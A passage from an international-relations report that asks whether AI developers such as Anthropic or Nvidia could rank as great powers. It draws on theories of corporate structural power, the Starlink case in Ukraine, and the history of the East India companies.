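Anthropic is far smaller. It made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 (Nolan) and another $567 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $17.0 billion (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its value added is therefore pay plus depreciation, minus the operating loss. If each of its 5,300 employees cost $2 million a year, which is probably too high, pay would come to $10.6 billion. Subtracting a full year of losses at the rate of those nine months leaves about $9 billion. Adding even $10 billion for depreciation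 would keep the total below 0.1 percent of US GDP. Press reports before its share offering gave a target valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, roughly the yearly output of Spain.

The figure is low partly because Anthropic buys so much of what it uses. Rijo reports that the company has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power, and most of that will count as the value added of cloud companies, chipmakers and their suppliers.

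These figures are snapshots of companies that are growing very fast. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year. If its value added kept doubling annually while US GDP stayed constant, it would equal half of US GDP in under six years, but its customers would need enough money to support that growth.

Scholars who rely on GDP treat it as latent power, wealth that a state can turn into armed force given time. Stimson's example is the United States, which had the world's 19th-largest military in 1939 and the most powerful one five years later. The US government could raise taxes and conscript millions of men, whereas a company with the same income would have to hire every soldier and find someone willing to sell it tanks.

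The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks GDP overstates the power of populous countries, because a large population also has to be fed, schooled and policed. He approximates the resources left over, which he calls net resources, by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. This formula gives implausible results for companies. Nvidia's around 40,000 employees each account for roughly $6 million of value added, compared with about $14,000 of GDP per person in China. Nvidia therefore scores nearly six times as high as China and about 70 percent as high as the United States, enough to pass Schweller's test. The formula works for countries because they bear the costs of their populations. Nvidia pays its staff well, but governments cover most of the costs of their schooling, old age and defense.

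### Whether one capability could outweigh the rest

National accounts can badly understate a weapon's military value. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion in total, less than 1 percent of American output for 1945 alone. AI's value in a conflict might likewise far exceed its sales, and a company that led in AI might not need a large population, territory or steel production to count as a pole.

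Waltz left some room for this, writing on the same page as his list that the weight of the items changes with time, which is part of what makes states hard to compare. The Dutch Republic benefited from such a change in the seventeenth century. It had about two million people, a tenth as many as France, but shipping and cheap credit had become so valuable that historians usually rank it among the great powers. It also spent its wealth on a large fleet and a hired army, so it did not stay a specialist for long.

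A firm's score on the composite index depends heavily on how the components are weighted. Suppose AI is added as a seventh component, and a firm holds 80 percent of the world's AI capability but scores zero on the other six, while the United States and China each hold 10 percent of AI capability. With equal weights, the firm scores 80 ÷ 7, or 11.4 percent. Using 2007 figures for the other six components, the United States scores 13.6 percent and China 18.5 percent. The firm has more than half of China's score, so it is a pole by Schweller's cut-off. If AI's weight rose from a seventh to about a fifth, the firm would overtake the United States.

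It reaches that level because an average lets a high score on one measure make up for zeros on the others, which Waltz's rule forbids. Whether the average or the rule is the better guide depends on how actors strong on only one measure have fared.

Small nuclear states are the best test of whether nuclear weapons are enough to make a state a pole. North Korea has perhaps fifty warheads and an economy less than half the size of Nvidia's operating profit for a single quarter. Its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, but it depends on China for most of its trade, and nobody counts it as a pole. Nobody counts Israel or Pakistan as one either. Shifrinson treats nuclear weapons as a boost to states that already have many other strengths, such as India. Waltz argued in chapter 8 of his book that nuclear weapons had not made the United States and the Soviet Union superpowers. The two states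 stood apart because they could exploit military technology on a large scale, and the world was already bipolar in the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union had no bomb.

The late 1940s are also the closest example of one state having a monopoly on a decisive weapon. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The American arsenal was tiny for most of that period, which weakens the evidence, and a monopoly on hundreds of bombs might have led to a different outcome.

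A nuclear weapon can do little except destroy or threaten, whereas AI might also design weapons, run factories and speed up research. If AI did all that for the company that owned it, the company would gain economic and military strength as well, and would no longer rely on one capability. Waltz's rule would then not prevent the company from counting as a pole.

If AI did not bring those other strengths, the company's status would depend largely on the size of its lead. A company with decisive capability, which by definition nobody could resist, would be the only pole. A smaller lead might make the company too dangerous to attack without letting it overpower anyone. Monteiro would not count such a company as a great power, for the same reason that he would leave out North Korea. The company might pass Shifrinson's looser test if governments began to plan around it as they plan around one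 another, but it would also need economic resources and diplomatic reach, which would have to come from a source other than AI.

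## How companies gain power over governments without armies

A company without territory or soldiers can get governments to do what it wants. Oil companies, banks and carmakers did so long before AI models existed, and political scientists have spent half a century explaining how. Most claims that companies now rival states build on those explanations.

### Private foreign policies

In the 1960s scholars of international politics mostly studied diplomats and soldiers. Nye and Keohane (1971), in *Transnational Relations and World Politics*, urged them to also study transnational relations, meaning contacts, coalitions and interactions across borders that governments' foreign-policy departments do not control. IBM's dealings with the Brazilian government fit this definition.

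Nye and Keohane listed five effects of transnational relations on politics between states. People's attitudes change, and interest groups in different countries link up. States come to depend on goods, money or skills from abroad, which makes some policies too damaging to pursue. Some governments gain new ways to influence others. Finally, organisations emerge with private foreign policies that may conflict with those of governments.

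The last two effects have opposite implications for corporate power. In the mid-1960s the United States wanted to slow France's nuclear weapons programme, so it forbade IBM's French subsidiary to sell certain computers to the French government. France needed IBM's machines, but Washington decided who could buy them. The international oil companies, by contrast, pursued their own policy of trying to foster cooperation between the United States and the Arab world, although supporters of Israel partly frustrated their efforts.

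Companies can also influence governments without an open dispute, because a government may change a policy to avoid a damaging confrontation. If a finance minister drops a bank tax because the banks would probably fight it, nobody records a victory for the banks. A tally of public conflicts would therefore understate the influence of companies, even if states won nearly all of them.

Nye and Keohane defined a significant actor in world politics broadly. An organisation had to be somewhat autonomous, control substantial resources and have political relationships across borders. The Catholic Church, multinational companies and revolutionary movements could all qualify. They wrote that states were still the most important actors and "virtually monopolize large-scale, organized force". Waltz, who defined a structure by its major actors alone, could have agreed with nearly all of this.

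Nye and Keohane also thought that few companies had outgrown their nationality. In 150 US-based multinationals of the 1960s, foreigners made up 21 percent of employees but only 1.5 percent of managers. They used the word "geocentric" for an organisation that had lost all special ties to one or two states. The leading AI developers are far from geocentric, since their headquarters and most of their senior people are in California.

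### Strange's four structures

The British scholar Susan Strange thought that looking only for open pressure missed much of the power in the world economy. Most writers had in mind relational power, which is A's ability to make B do something B would not otherwise do. Strange was more interested in structural power, the power to shape the arrangements within which others must act. A government uses relational power when it threatens a foreign bank with a fine. It has structural power if much of the world borrows in its currency, because foreign banks then have to plan around its interest rates, even when its officials aren't thinking about those banks.

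In *States and Markets* (1988), Strange traced structural power to control over security, production, credit and knowledge (the passage is reprinted in Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). Companies are weakest in security, where power belongs to those who can protect people from violence or expose them to it. In *Revisiting Structural Power in the Global Economy*, Shukla reads Strange as saying that security was the only one of the four that states still dominated.

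Power over production means deciding what people make, where and by what methods. Shukla's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Shukla treats it as an autonomous holder of structural power, one of the multinationals that compete with states to set the rules. Chip designers everywhere have to plan around TSMC's factories, but the US government has also limited which customers TSMC can supply. In 2020 the United States extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories make with American equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei, one of its largest customers.

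Control over credit matters because credit lets people buy things before they have earned the money. Nye and Keohane had already noted that about twenty banks could defeat the efforts of national monetary authorities in the short run, even in very powerful countries. In the 2008 financial crisis, though, many of the largest banks survived only because governments and central banks lent them money.

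Power over knowledge belongs to those who have knowledge and can set the terms on which others get access to it. Strange thought this kind of power was especially likely to lie beyond any state's control, and it is the kind that AI developers most clearly have. Chesterman (2025) reports in *Silicon Sovereigns* that around 70 percent of new PhDs in AI now go into industry, up from about 20 percent two decades ago. A government that wants to regulate a frontier model, or use one in its armed forces, may need the developer to explain what the model can do.

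*Strangely inspired* (Haggart and Germain 2025) revises Strange's scheme so that knowledge shapes the other three structures: security, production and finance. On this view, a company that led in AI could affect how armies fight, how factories work and who gets a loan. But the company might not set the terms of access to its knowledge alone. The Trump administration, for example, restricted who could use Anthropic's Fable 5.

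Strange saw companies as more than rivals of states. In 1988, arguing against scholars who thought the United States was in decline, she wrote that the American government "and the corporations dependent upon it" had kept their structural power, which counts the companies' strength on the American side. By 1996, in *Politics and production*, a chapter of *The Retreat of the State*, she had come to see transnational companies as political institutions themselves. She meant that they had political relations with society at large, and that these mattered more than their dealings with particular governments. She was not claiming that they secretly ran foreign policy.

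Structural power is also hard to measure. According to Haggart and Germain, the political scientist Carla Norrlöf criticized Strange for using imprecise benchmarks and never properly explaining how the four structures interact. Without a common measure, nobody can say whether TSMC has more structural power than Italy, let alone whether it belongs in the top rank.

### Why governments court investors

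In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom traced corporate influence to the fact that private managers in a market economy decide how much to invest, where to build and whom to hire. A government can forbid a company to dump waste in a river, but it can't normally order the company to build a factory that would lose money. It has to offer inducements, such as low taxes or a new road. Because voters punish politicians for unemployment, officials pay attention to what business wants even when no one lobbies them. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. Menninger's *Political Science and the Corporation* quotes his conclusion that the large private corporation "fits oddly into democratic theory".

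In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland applies Lindblom's idea to Tesla's car factory in the German state of Brandenburg. Tesla built most of the factory on provisional permits, before the state gave its final approval in March 2022. Two years later, about 65 percent of voters in the surrounding municipality, Grünheide, opposed an expansion in a non-binding poll. The local council approved a smaller expansion three months after that.

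Other scholars, known as pluralists, see business as one interest group among many, a view that an essay in The Public Interest contrasts with Lindblom's. They argue that the power of business changes with public opinion, the state of the economy and the strength of its opponents. In 1970, for example, American carmakers were among the largest companies in the world, but they could not stop Congress from passing strict emissions limits.

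Even if Lindblom was right, his argument is about business as a whole. Politicians need investment, but rarely from one particular company. The same problem affects a finding by Stefania Vitali and colleagues, who traced chains of share ownership and calculated that 147 companies held nearly 40 percent of the control over the economic value of the world's multinationals. Those companies have different owners and strategies, so they are not a single pole, just as an alliance is not.

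Governments also compete with one another for investment. *Rival States, Rival Firms* (Strange, Stopford and Henley, 1991) studied this competition in Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia. In its opening chapter, *The New Diplomacy*, Stopford and Strange proposed that states now competed more for the means to create wealth within their borders than for more territory. Wealth was still a means to power, but mainly the power to keep order at home. States therefore needed technology, capital and access to markets that companies controlled. Diplomacy became triangular, as governments bargained with other governments and with companies, and companies bargained among themselves.

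TSMC's factories in Arizona are a recent case. The US government dealt with Taiwan's government over security and trade, and in 2024 it agreed to give TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants. TSMC also needed American customers such as Apple to buy the chips. In *Revisiting Rival States* (2005), Stopford recalled how governments had gone from distrusting multinationals to offering them lavish incentives.

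Stopford and Strange's account applies less to great powers than it may seem to. A government that cares more about jobs than conquest will give companies more attention, but it can do so only while it feels fairly safe. Their book came out in 1991, as the Cold War was ending. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments accepted large losses of trade and raised their military spending.

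### What a threat to leave is worth

Companies get some of their bargaining power from the possibility that they will move. Suppose a firm makes a yearly profit of r before tax in the country where it operates. Abroad it could make r* a year after tax, and moving would cost m a year, counting new buildings, lost staff and everything else. If the government taxes profits at a rate t, the firm keeps (1 − t)r by staying and gets r* − m by leaving. It is willing to stay as long as (1 − t)r is at least r* − m, so the highest tax it will tolerate is

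t = 1 − (r* − m)/r

Suppose a firm would make $10 million a year before tax by staying (r) and $8 million by leaving, before moving costs (r*). If moving costs $1 million a year, the firm would make $7 million by leaving, so it will tolerate a tax of up to 30 percent. If moving costs $5 million a year, it would make $3 million by leaving and will tolerate a tax of up to 70 percent. Each extra million in moving costs lets the government raise the tax by another ten percentage points before the firm leaves.

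Other governments can lower the limit. If one offers a subsidy that raises a firm's profit abroad from $8 million to $9 million, and moving costs $1 million, the firm will tolerate only 20 percent. Officials can do this arithmetic themselves, so the firm needn't threaten to leave or even want to. If moving would cost more than the firm could earn abroad, a threat to leave is not credible, although the firm could still close down.

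The formula gives the most a government could charge without losing the firm, which may be well above what it actually charges. It also leaves out how much the government would suffer if the firm left. A small country with one big employer might be afraid to go near the limit, while a large country might exceed it and accept the loss.

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts to the government once a company has invested. Before a mining company digs a mine, it can choose among several countries and has nothing to move, so m is zero and the country in the example can charge at most 20 percent. Once the company has sunk its money into shafts, railways and a port, m might rise to 5 and the limit to 70 percent. The government can then discard the original terms. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

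Chile's copper mines followed this pattern. Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, had developed the largest ones over several decades. The government raised their taxes, bought majority stakes in the late 1960s and nationalised the mines in 1971, after a unanimous vote in Chile's Congress.

A company that expects to pay 70 percent may never invest, because it would keep only $3 million a year in the example, against $8 million elsewhere. The government would then lose even the 20 percent it could have had, so it has a reason to bind itself in advance, for instance by signing a treaty that lets investors take disputes to international arbitration. Companies can also protect themselves by keeping an essential part of the business abroad. A government that seizes a car plant still needs the parent company's designs for next year's model. Vernon expected the bargain to last longer where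 technology kept changing, and Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study of manufacturing in developing countries supported this.

AI companies have some features of both industries. A data centre is as hard to move as a mine, but its chips become outdated within several years and its models need frequent replacement. A foreign government that seized one would get ageing hardware and perhaps an old model, so a company's bargain with a host country should hold up fairly well. The leading developers' threat to leave the United States is much weaker. They could copy a model onto a few disks, but they would also have to move thousands of employees and find an enormous supply of chips and electricity abroad, and the US government could make moving even harder by forbidding exports.

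### The realist reply

Realists replied to the transnational scholars that states had made the world safe for multinationals. Robert Gilpin, an American political economist, argued in 1975 that multinationals flourished because they served the interests of the dominant state. *States versus Corporations* (Babic, Fichtner and Heemskerk 2017) quotes his view that the multinational "reflects perceived national interests" of the United States. American forces protected the countries where American firms invested, and American governments pressed for open markets. Gilpin expected the companies' freedom to shrink if Washington withdrew this support.

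Stephen Krasner, another American realist, similarly argued in 1976 that world trade was most likely to be open when a single state was economically dominant and still rising. In *Defending the National Interest* (1978), he examined American policy on foreign raw materials to see whether companies were directing the government. He found that officials had their own aims and sometimes overrode business preferences. He thought that when the United States used force, its leaders cared more about resisting communism than about protecting a particular investment.

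The realist reply is a strong account of where corporate power came from, but an actor can become independent of a state it once relied on. The United States, for example, began as colonies that depended on the British navy. To show that companies remain subordinate, a realist has to show that governments can still withdraw what they gave, which may be true for some companies and not others.

Babic and colleagues argued that researchers should analyze states and companies side by side and find out case by case which prevails. They rejected both the view that states always dominate and the opposing view, common among scholars of transnational capitalism, that mobile capital has escaped state control. They drew on Vernon's description of states and multinationals as two systems, each useful to the other but with conflicting features.

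A ranking of states and companies by their 2016 revenue shows how large companies had become. Using revenue for both avoids comparing company sales with countries' GDP. The top nine were all countries, but companies took 71 of the top 100 places. Walmart came tenth with $482 billion, ahead of Spain and Australia, and Apple was slightly ahead of Belgium.

Babic and colleagues admitted that revenue is a crude proxy for power, and their own table illustrates the problem. It ranks Russia 32nd, with revenue of $187 billion, one place below McKesson, an American distributor of medicines. McKesson spends most of its revenue on drugs that it resells, whereas Russia can spend its taxes on an army. Three of the five largest companies in the table, State Grid, China National Petroleum and Sinopec, belonged to the Chinese state, so treating the companies as rivals of states would mean counting China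 as a rival of itself.

### The technopolar thesis

Bremmer's 2021 essay made a bolder claim than any of these scholars did. *Technopolarity* (2023), from Eurasia Group, the consultancy Bremmer founded, defines technopolarity as an emerging order in which the largest technology companies rival states as the main players in international affairs. It credits the companies with two advantages. They dominate digital space, where people spend more and more of their lives and which governments do not control. They also provide much of the infrastructure that economies need, from cloud computing to payment systems.

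Bremmer opened in 2021 with the example of Facebook and Twitter suspending President Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. No government had told them to. It was a striking use of private power against the head of the companies' own home state, but both companies had restored his accounts by early 2023. In January 2025, with Trump back in office, Facebook's owner Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension.

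The claim about digital space is also weak because digital space depends on physical things. Companies need cables, offices, bank accounts and staff, all of which are in some country. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block X (formerly Twitter) after it refused to remove certain accounts and closed its Brazilian office. Within weeks, X blocked the accounts, appointed a legal representative and paid its fines, and the judge let it return in October.

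In the extracts that Boston Global Forum published, Walt first objects that companies depend on governments. Governments grant them the privileges of limited liability and legal personhood, and American law protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. In an emergency, people turn to their government, not to the head of Apple. Walt also cites Huawei's loss of its chip supply.

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, wrote in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing* (2022) that it was "bonkers" to think of technology companies as states with increasingly unchecked influence. He pointed out that China had blocked the sale of TikTok to an American buyer, and that the United States had restricted chip exports even though this hurt Apple and Intel. He also noted that Elon Musk, who controls the rocket company SpaceX, needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and promised to follow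 European rules. Drezner wrote that capital also depends on the state, in response to the Marxist claim that the state depends on capital. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* adds that companies have no equivalent to a government's power to break them up.

Drezner took Meta's falling share price and ageing users as signs that corporate power was fleeting, but Meta has since become far more valuable than it was before the fall. His evidence about state control has held up better. Congress passed a law requiring a sale of TikTok's American business, and the American and Chinese governments negotiated over the terms. In January 2026 TikTok's owner transferred control of that business to a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors.

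Bremmer conceded a good deal to the critics in 2025. In 2021 he had divided technology companies into globalists, national champions and techno-utopians, who hoped to make governments obsolete. By 2025, he wrote, trade barriers had damaged globalists such as Apple, while national champions such as Microsoft and Palantir were profiting from close ties to Washington. Some techno-utopians were now trying to capture the state rather than escape it. Musk had spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and had received sweeping authority over federal agencies.

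The state grants this kind of influence and can take it back. Musk left his government role at the end of May 2025 and quarrelled publicly with Trump within a week.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the best test of the technopolar thesis because it was used in a war. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded, Russian hackers disabled a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces relied on. Two days later a Ukrainian minister appealed to Elon Musk on Twitter, and Starlink was working in Ukraine within hours. Ukrainian soldiers soon used it to direct artillery and fly drones.

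Musk then limited how Ukraine could use Starlink. In September 2022 he refused to extend coverage to waters off Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, later saying that this would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. That same month, according to a 2025 Reuters investigation, he ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine during a Ukrainian advance, and troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX disputed the report. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also restricted the use of Starlink for controlling attack drones.

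Musk's decisions mattered, and Ukraine could not overrule them. Bremmer concluded that Musk had changed the course of the war by himself more than once. This seems right about February 2022 but doubtful about Crimea, because Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet in Sevastopol with sea drones in October 2022 and forced much of it to leave the port over the next two years.

Musk's position towards his own government was different. Bremmer recounts that even the Pentagon could not change his mind about Crimea, but Musk said in 2023 that he would have switched Starlink on there if the president had directed him to, and that no such directive came. We can't be sure he would have obeyed, but failing to persuade him without ordering him is only weak evidence that the American government had no authority over him.

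Governments responded mainly by paying for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Poland bought about half of Ukraine's terminals, and the US aid agency paid for others. After Musk complained about the cost in autumn 2022 and threatened to stop funding the service, the Pentagon signed its own contract with SpaceX in 2023. According to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, SpaceX also agreed to sell American agencies full control over some of the equipment, so that the company would no longer have to decide where that equipment worked.

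In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals agreement. Musk denied it. If the report is accurate, Ukraine's dependence on a private company gave Washington leverage, much as France's dependence on IBM had sixty years earlier.

European governments began looking for a substitute. Germany paid for Ukraine to use the French company Eutelsat's satellites, but in April 2025 Eutelsat had fewer than a thousand terminals there, while Starlink had roughly 50,000. Ukraine continued to rely on SpaceX and worked with it more closely. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using Starlink without permission. SpaceX could now disrupt the communications of a nuclear-armed great power's troops, though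 only on a service they had no right to use.

### From influence to rank

Turkey also shaped both sides' options in Ukraine. In the first week of the invasion, it closed the straits into the Black Sea to both sides' warships under a 1936 treaty, so Russia could not replace the ships it lost there with others from its northern or Pacific fleets. This probably affected the naval war more than Musk's refusal over Crimea did. Yet nobody counts Turkey as a pole, because although it controls something that others need, its other capabilities put it well below the top rank.

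Structural power, the power to shape what states can do, does not by itself put a company in the top rank of powers or free it from its home state's control. Yet arguments for technopolarity often imply that this power is enough to make a company something like a pole.

Structural power might weaken that control, though. If a government came to depend on a company so heavily that enforcing its orders would do the government too much harm, the company would have no effective superior, even if it were still legally subject to the government. In *The New Superpowers*, Kitchen recounts that Joseph Dunford, then America's most senior military officer, said keeping a technological edge would depend very much on partnership with industry. Kitchen takes this as evidence that the United States can no longer secure itself alone. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing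 drone footage with AI, after more than 4,000 employees signed a protest petition. The Pentagon could not make Google's engineers want the work, but it continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

SpaceX is harder to replace. When Trump and Musk quarrelled in June 2025, Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts, and Musk answered that SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA needed to carry astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. Each side depended on the other, since the government would have needed several years to replace SpaceX, and SpaceX needed the government's permission for every launch.

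## When corporations had armies: the East India companies

Unlike SpaceX, which can bargain with Washington but has no soldiers, the English East India Company was a company-state, a chartered corporation that governed territory and waged war. English merchants founded it in 1600, and the Dutch Republic set up a rival, known as the VOC, two years later. In 1805 the English company had about 154,500 soldiers and taxed many millions of people, while paying dividends to shareholders in London.

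### What the charters allowed

The Dutch charter of 1602 (Reynders and Gerritsen 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*) gave the Dutch East India Company (VOC) a monopoly on Dutch trade with Asia for twenty-one years. East of the Cape of Good Hope, the company could sign contracts with princes, build forts, appoint governors and judges, and keep troops, all in the name of the States General, the assembly that governed the Dutch Republic. The company's governors and soldiers swore loyalty to both the company and the States General, which had to approve senior appointments overseas.

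The charter also barred the Dutch state from using the VOC's ships, cannon or ammunition without the company's consent. An analyst adding up Dutch power in 1602 therefore could not simply have included them.

VOC captains offered Asian rulers protection against Portugal and Spain. In return, as World History Commons describes, the rulers promised to sell their spices to the company at a fixed price, and the company used force to make them keep that promise. In 1621 it killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands to secure the supply of nutmeg.

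*The Rise of the Company-State* points out that the English company's first charter, unlike the Dutch one, gave it no explicit power to wage war and conduct diplomacy. It gained such powers over the next eight decades, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022). From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1669 the king gave it Bombay, and by 1677 it could mint money.

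Despite these rights, the East India Company was a minor power in the seventeenth century and its opponents repeatedly defeated it, according to Kaushik Roy's *The Hybrid Military Establishment of the East India Company in South Asia* (2011). After it went to war with the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, its envoys had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine before he let it trade again.

### Trade, taxes and soldiers

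The Mughal Empire began to break up after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, and its former governors and commanders fought over its revenue. In 1757 about 3,000 Company troops defeated the ruler of Bengal, who had some 50,000, at Plassey. Several of his commanders had made a deal with the Company and held back, which is why one Indian historian called Plassey a transaction rather than a battle. The Company won a harder fight at Buxar in 1764. The following year the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* (Bérubé, 2020) stresses that this also burdened the Company with the judicial and military duties of a territorial empire.

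Before Plassey, the Company had shipped silver from London to pay for Indian textiles. Afterward, it could buy them with Bengal's taxes and sell them in London. The taxes also paid for soldiers, who conquered new districts or guarded allied rulers in return for tribute. The added income paid for more soldiers and made lenders more willing to finance the next war.

Indian rulers tried to do the same, but war tended to shrink their revenue. Tirthankar Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, explains that they often paid commanders with the right to collect a district's taxes. The longer the fighting lasted, the more of these rights a ruler gave away and the less money reached the treasury. The Company paid regular wages instead. It also auctioned the estates of Bengal landlords who fell behind with their taxes, which made the others pay. Bengal's revenue rose from about £2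 million a year under its last independent rulers to over £5 million 25 years after the Company took over, although the land produced no more than before. A famine in 1770, early in this period, killed at least a million people.

Geography also helped the Company. Bengal yielded about £52 per square mile in 1795, compared with roughly £33 in the lands of the Peshwa, the chief minister who led the Maratha confederacy, and £14 in what remained of Mysore in 1799. The Company's Bengal army also had a near-monopoly on saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder.

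The table compares the Company with two of its Indian rivals and the British Crown. The Company's army figures come from the encyclopedia entry *Indian Army*, which gives separate strengths for its three regional armies. The other Indian figures come from Tirthankar Roy, and those for the Crown are approximate.

| | Army, 1760s | Army, around 1800 | Revenue, 1760s | Revenue, around 1800 | Territory in square miles |
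|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Company | 18,230 (1763) | 154,500 (1805) | £3m (1764) | £8m (1800) | 110,000 in Bengal alone (1795) |
| Mysore | 23,000 (1767) | 58,000 (1790) | £0.8m (1770) | £2.8m (1792) | 29,000 (1799, after its defeat) |
| Marathas | 70,000 (1761) | 50,000 (1803) | £4m (Peshwa only, 1765) | £4m (Peshwa only, 1800) | 120,000 (1800) |
| British Crown | 45,000 (1764) | 160,000 (1805) | £10m (1765) | over £30m (1800) | 120,000 (Britain and Ireland) |

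The army columns exaggerate the Company's lead over the Indian states. The Company's figures cover its whole standing army, while the Indian ones mostly cover the troops in a single battle or campaign. Roy thinks the Marathas could never bring more than a third of their total strength to one battle, so on paper they may have had as many men as the Company in 1803. The Company's advantage was that it could pay its men. It spent 81 percent of its revenue on its military in 1796–97. At that rate, £8 million of revenue would have supported about £6.5 million of military spending, well above the Peshwa's whole income.

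Estimates of the size of the Company's army also vary. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* puts it at 250,000 by the early nineteenth century, but a parliamentary return for 1808 gives 153,000, which is much closer to the 1805 figure. Srivastava writes that by 1800 the Company had a larger military force than England. The Company's army was larger than the British army in peacetime, but during the war against Napoleon the two were about the same size, and the Crown also had more than 100,000 men in its navy.

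### A pole in South Asia

A regional system is a group of powers that fight and ally with one another much more than with outsiders. Its poles are the actors in the top rank there, whatever their rank in the world. Athens and Sparta were the poles of classical Greece, for example, though the Persian Empire was far larger than either.

Eighteenth-century South Asia was such a system, and it fits Posen's account of the scramble for security after an empire collapses. By the 1770s the Company was clearly among the system's top powers, with a population, territory, army and treasury comparable to those of the Marathas. It takes more care to judge whether the Company met this report's other conditions for a corporate pole, which are having no effective superior, seeking to survive and providing its own defence.

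The Mughal emperor was the Company's nominal superior in India, but he could not enforce his wishes. Within a decade of his grant, the Company stopped paying the tribute it had promised him in return. Its superiors in London had more power, but a letter to India and the reply took about ten months, long enough for the Company's men to start a war and make peace. In 1784 the directors told Warren Hastings, the governor-general, not to interfere in disputes between the "Country Powers", meaning the Indian states. Hastings intervened in Delhi anyway, arguing that the emperor was too weak to count as a Country Power.

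The Company fought the French East India Company in southern India from 1749 to 1754, mostly through rival Indian princes, even though Britain and France were not formally at war. The two companies then negotiated their own settlement in secret, dividing territory and exchanging prisoners. When the Crown asked in 1769 for its naval commander to have a vote on the Company's councils in India, the directors refused. They let him join only in decisions on war and peace, and only when the king's forces took part.

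Indian rulers treated the Company like any other dangerous neighbour. In 1780 Mysore, the Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad allied against it. Mysore destroyed a Company force at Pollilur that September, in one of the worst defeats the British had suffered in India. The alliance failed for familiar reasons. The Nizam hardly fought, and Hastings bought off one of the Maratha chiefs and made peace with the rest in 1782, leaving Mysore to fight on alone.

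Ten years later the Marathas and the Nizam joined the Company against Mysore and shared the land they took from it. In 1803 two Maratha chiefs went to war with the Company. A third, Holkar, didn't fight the Company until the following year, after the others had made peace. By 1818 the Company had defeated them all. Its revenue had reached £13 million, while the Peshwa's had fallen to £1.6 million.

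Balance-of-power theory describes the Indian rulers' behaviour quite well, even though one of the powers was a corporation. They feared the Company, but Mysore was also dangerous, and each preferred to let others do the fighting. They also treated the Company as a possible ally. Srivastava reports that in 1785, after the Company publicly rebuked the Maratha ruler Mahadji Shinde, envoys from several Indian states offered to join the English against him.

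The Company's weak point was defence. On land it relied mainly on Indian soldiers whom it paid itself, and it usually also paid for the regiments that the Crown lent it. At sea it depended on the Royal Navy for much of its defence. The navy helped it recapture Calcutta in 1757 and fought off a French fleet in 1782 and 1783. Great powers have often depended on allies at sea, and the American colonists needed a French fleet to win at Yorktown in 1781. So although a strict reader could say that the Company was never self-reliant, it seems fair to count it as a pole in South Asia from 1765 until the mid-1780s. After that, the British government gained so much control over the Company's foreign policy that the pole was increasingly Britain.

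### Why it was not a pole in Europe

On capabilities alone, the Company might have counted as a pole even in Europe. Prussia, which historians routinely list among the great powers, had somewhat more than 200,000 soldiers in 1806, and its revenue was probably smaller than the Company's. But most of the Company's soldiers had enlisted to serve in Asia, and it had no battle fleet to bring them to Europe or to protect its trade in the Atlantic.

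The Company was also effectively subordinate to the British government. Its directors, shareholders and warehouses were in London, where ministers could summon its chairman at short notice. The government treated the Company's conquests as bargaining chips. In 1811 British and Company troops captured Java from the Dutch, who were then under French rule. Britain returned the island under an 1814 treaty because it wanted a friendly and reasonably strong Netherlands next to France. European governments therefore had no reason to balance against the Company separately from Britain.

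This is absorption, in which a company's strength counts as its home state's power because the state controls how the company uses it. It applied to the Company in Europe while the Company acted as a separate power in India. Analysts adding up great-power capabilities for the 1770s would therefore do best to count its army separately in a table of South Asia and under Britain in a table of the world.

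The VOC was also powerful in Asia but dependent in Europe. Britain captured many of its ships and trading posts in a war with the Dutch Republic from 1780 to 1784, and the company never recovered. The Dutch state took over the company and its debts in 1796 and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799.

### How the Crown took over the Company

The English company lost its independence over 85 years, usually when it needed money or a new charter. In 1767 Parliament began to ask who owned Bengal, and the company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year to settle the matter. It could not keep up the payments. Wars, corruption and the loss of its American tea trade to Dutch smugglers nearly bankrupted it in 1772.

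The prime minister, Lord North, offered the Company a bail-out of £1.5 million in return for more control. The directors said they would rather refuse the money than accept his terms, but they had few other ways to raise it. The Regulating Act of 1773 created the post of governor-general, and Parliament gave it to Hastings, who already governed Bengal. North did not press the question of who owned Bengal. The Company had many friends in Parliament, and Indian revenue reached Britain mainly through its monopoly.

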